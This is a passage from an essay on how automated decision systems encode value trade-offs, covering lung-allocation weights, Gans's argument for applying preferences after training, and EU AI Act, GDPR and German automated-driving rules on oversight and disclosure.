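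There may also be trade-offs that a majority shouldn't be free to make. *Ethics of allocation of donor organs* discusses a proposal by the ethicist Robert Veatch to rank principles of justice above producing the most benefit. Equal treatment regardless of sex or ethnicity would then constrain any choice of weights. This makes priorities explicit without assigning them numbers, but people must still decide what counts as unequal treatment. The lung score gives shorter patients extra points because lungs that fit them are scarce, which some would call equal treatment and others a departure from it.

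### When to apply preferences

Where the weights are in a system matters if a public body or a user may later change them. The lung score keeps its survival predictions separate from the weights, so the board could change its priorities without retraining anything. The alternative is to build the preferences into training by penalising some errors more heavily than others. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, a working paper for the US National Bureau of Economic Research, asks when separation is best.

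Suppose a model estimates the risk that patients have a disease, and a doctor decides whom to treat. The doctor should treat anyone whose risk is above

harm of needless treatment / (harm of needless treatment + harm of a missed case).

If a missed case is four times as bad as needless treatment, the threshold for treatment is a 20% risk. If three equally large groups of patients have risks of 10%, 30% and 70%, the doctor should treat the second and third groups. Training a model only for that threshold does little to make it distinguish between those two groups, so it might report a risk of 50% for everyone in them.

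Merging the groups does no harm until priorities change. If the treatment turns out to have serious side effects, the threshold might rise to 60%. With a model that had kept the groups apart, the doctor would treat only the patients at 70%. The model that merged them gives 50% for all of the patients, so the doctor would treat nobody. Gans proves that when building in preferences makes a model less informative in this way, training without them and applying them afterwards is at least as good for any later decision made by maximising expected utility.

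The result assumes that people apply their preferences correctly. Suppose the right threshold for treatment is 20%, but busy doctors treat only patients whose reported risk is at least 50%. They miss the group at 30% when they use the more informative model, but correctly treat both groups when they use the cruder one. Gans concludes that designers should keep preferences separate when objectives may change, and build them in when people's difficulty applying them is the bigger problem.

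Expected utility requires complete preferences, so the theorem doesn't directly cover someone who finds two options incomparable, but the practical reasoning still applies. A machine that stores a separate score for each objective can test several weights, show its user where they favor different options, and adopt new ones later, while one trained on a single weighted total may have discarded the information needed to do this. Chaput's agent falls between the two because it shows users separate interests but relied on fixed weights to find the actions it offers them.

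### What the law and official ethics require

European rules mostly give people rights over individual decisions and barely address who chooses the weights. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. The Act originally applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

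An overseer who sees one ranked list can't tell whether the top two candidates would swap places under another reasonable set of weights. Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't say that people need to know this to interpret the list correctly, though one could argue that they do. Annex IV comes closer to requiring explicit trade-offs, because makers must record what a system is designed to optimise, how much its parameters matter, and any trade-offs they made in meeting the Act's technical requirements. However, this documentation is for regulators, and the people the system ranks have no general right to see it.

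Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. When the exception is for a contract or consent, people can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. Other articles entitle them to meaningful information about the logic involved. In 2025, after a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit check, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a complex formula is not a sufficient explanation. It suggested that showing how different personal data would have changed the outcome might be enough.

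A rejected applicant can learn from such an explanation that another €200 of monthly income would have secured the contract, but not whether a slightly different but equally defensible weight on income would also have done so. The income figure helps them do better next time, but they could challenge the rule more easily if they also knew about the weight.

Germany's ethics commission on automated driving said in its 2017 report that when an accident is unavoidable, protecting people comes before protecting animals or property. It said that genuine dilemmas, such as a choice between one human life and another, depend too much on the particular situation to be standardised or programmed in an ethically unquestionable way. The commission prohibited distinguishing between people by age, sex or physical condition, and offsetting victims against each other, but allowed that general programming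 to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. A 2021 German law on autonomous vehicles adopted the priority for human life and the ban on weighing personal characteristics.

These rules state what a car must not consider, but they leave open what it should do when two people are in equal danger. They also apply to emergencies, whereas most driving involves trading small risks against comfort and speed. A rule that put safety strictly first in ordinary driving would keep cars at walking pace.

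None of these texts requires a machine to disclose that its options were incomparable, or even that its choice depended on a disputed weight. An organisation that already publishes its weights could easily add this disclosure. The lung network could rerun each match with placement efficiency weighted at 10% and at 15%, and report how often a different patient would have come first. If that happened in one match in 200, the dispute would matter to few patients, but one in five would make a much stronger case for reopening the decision.
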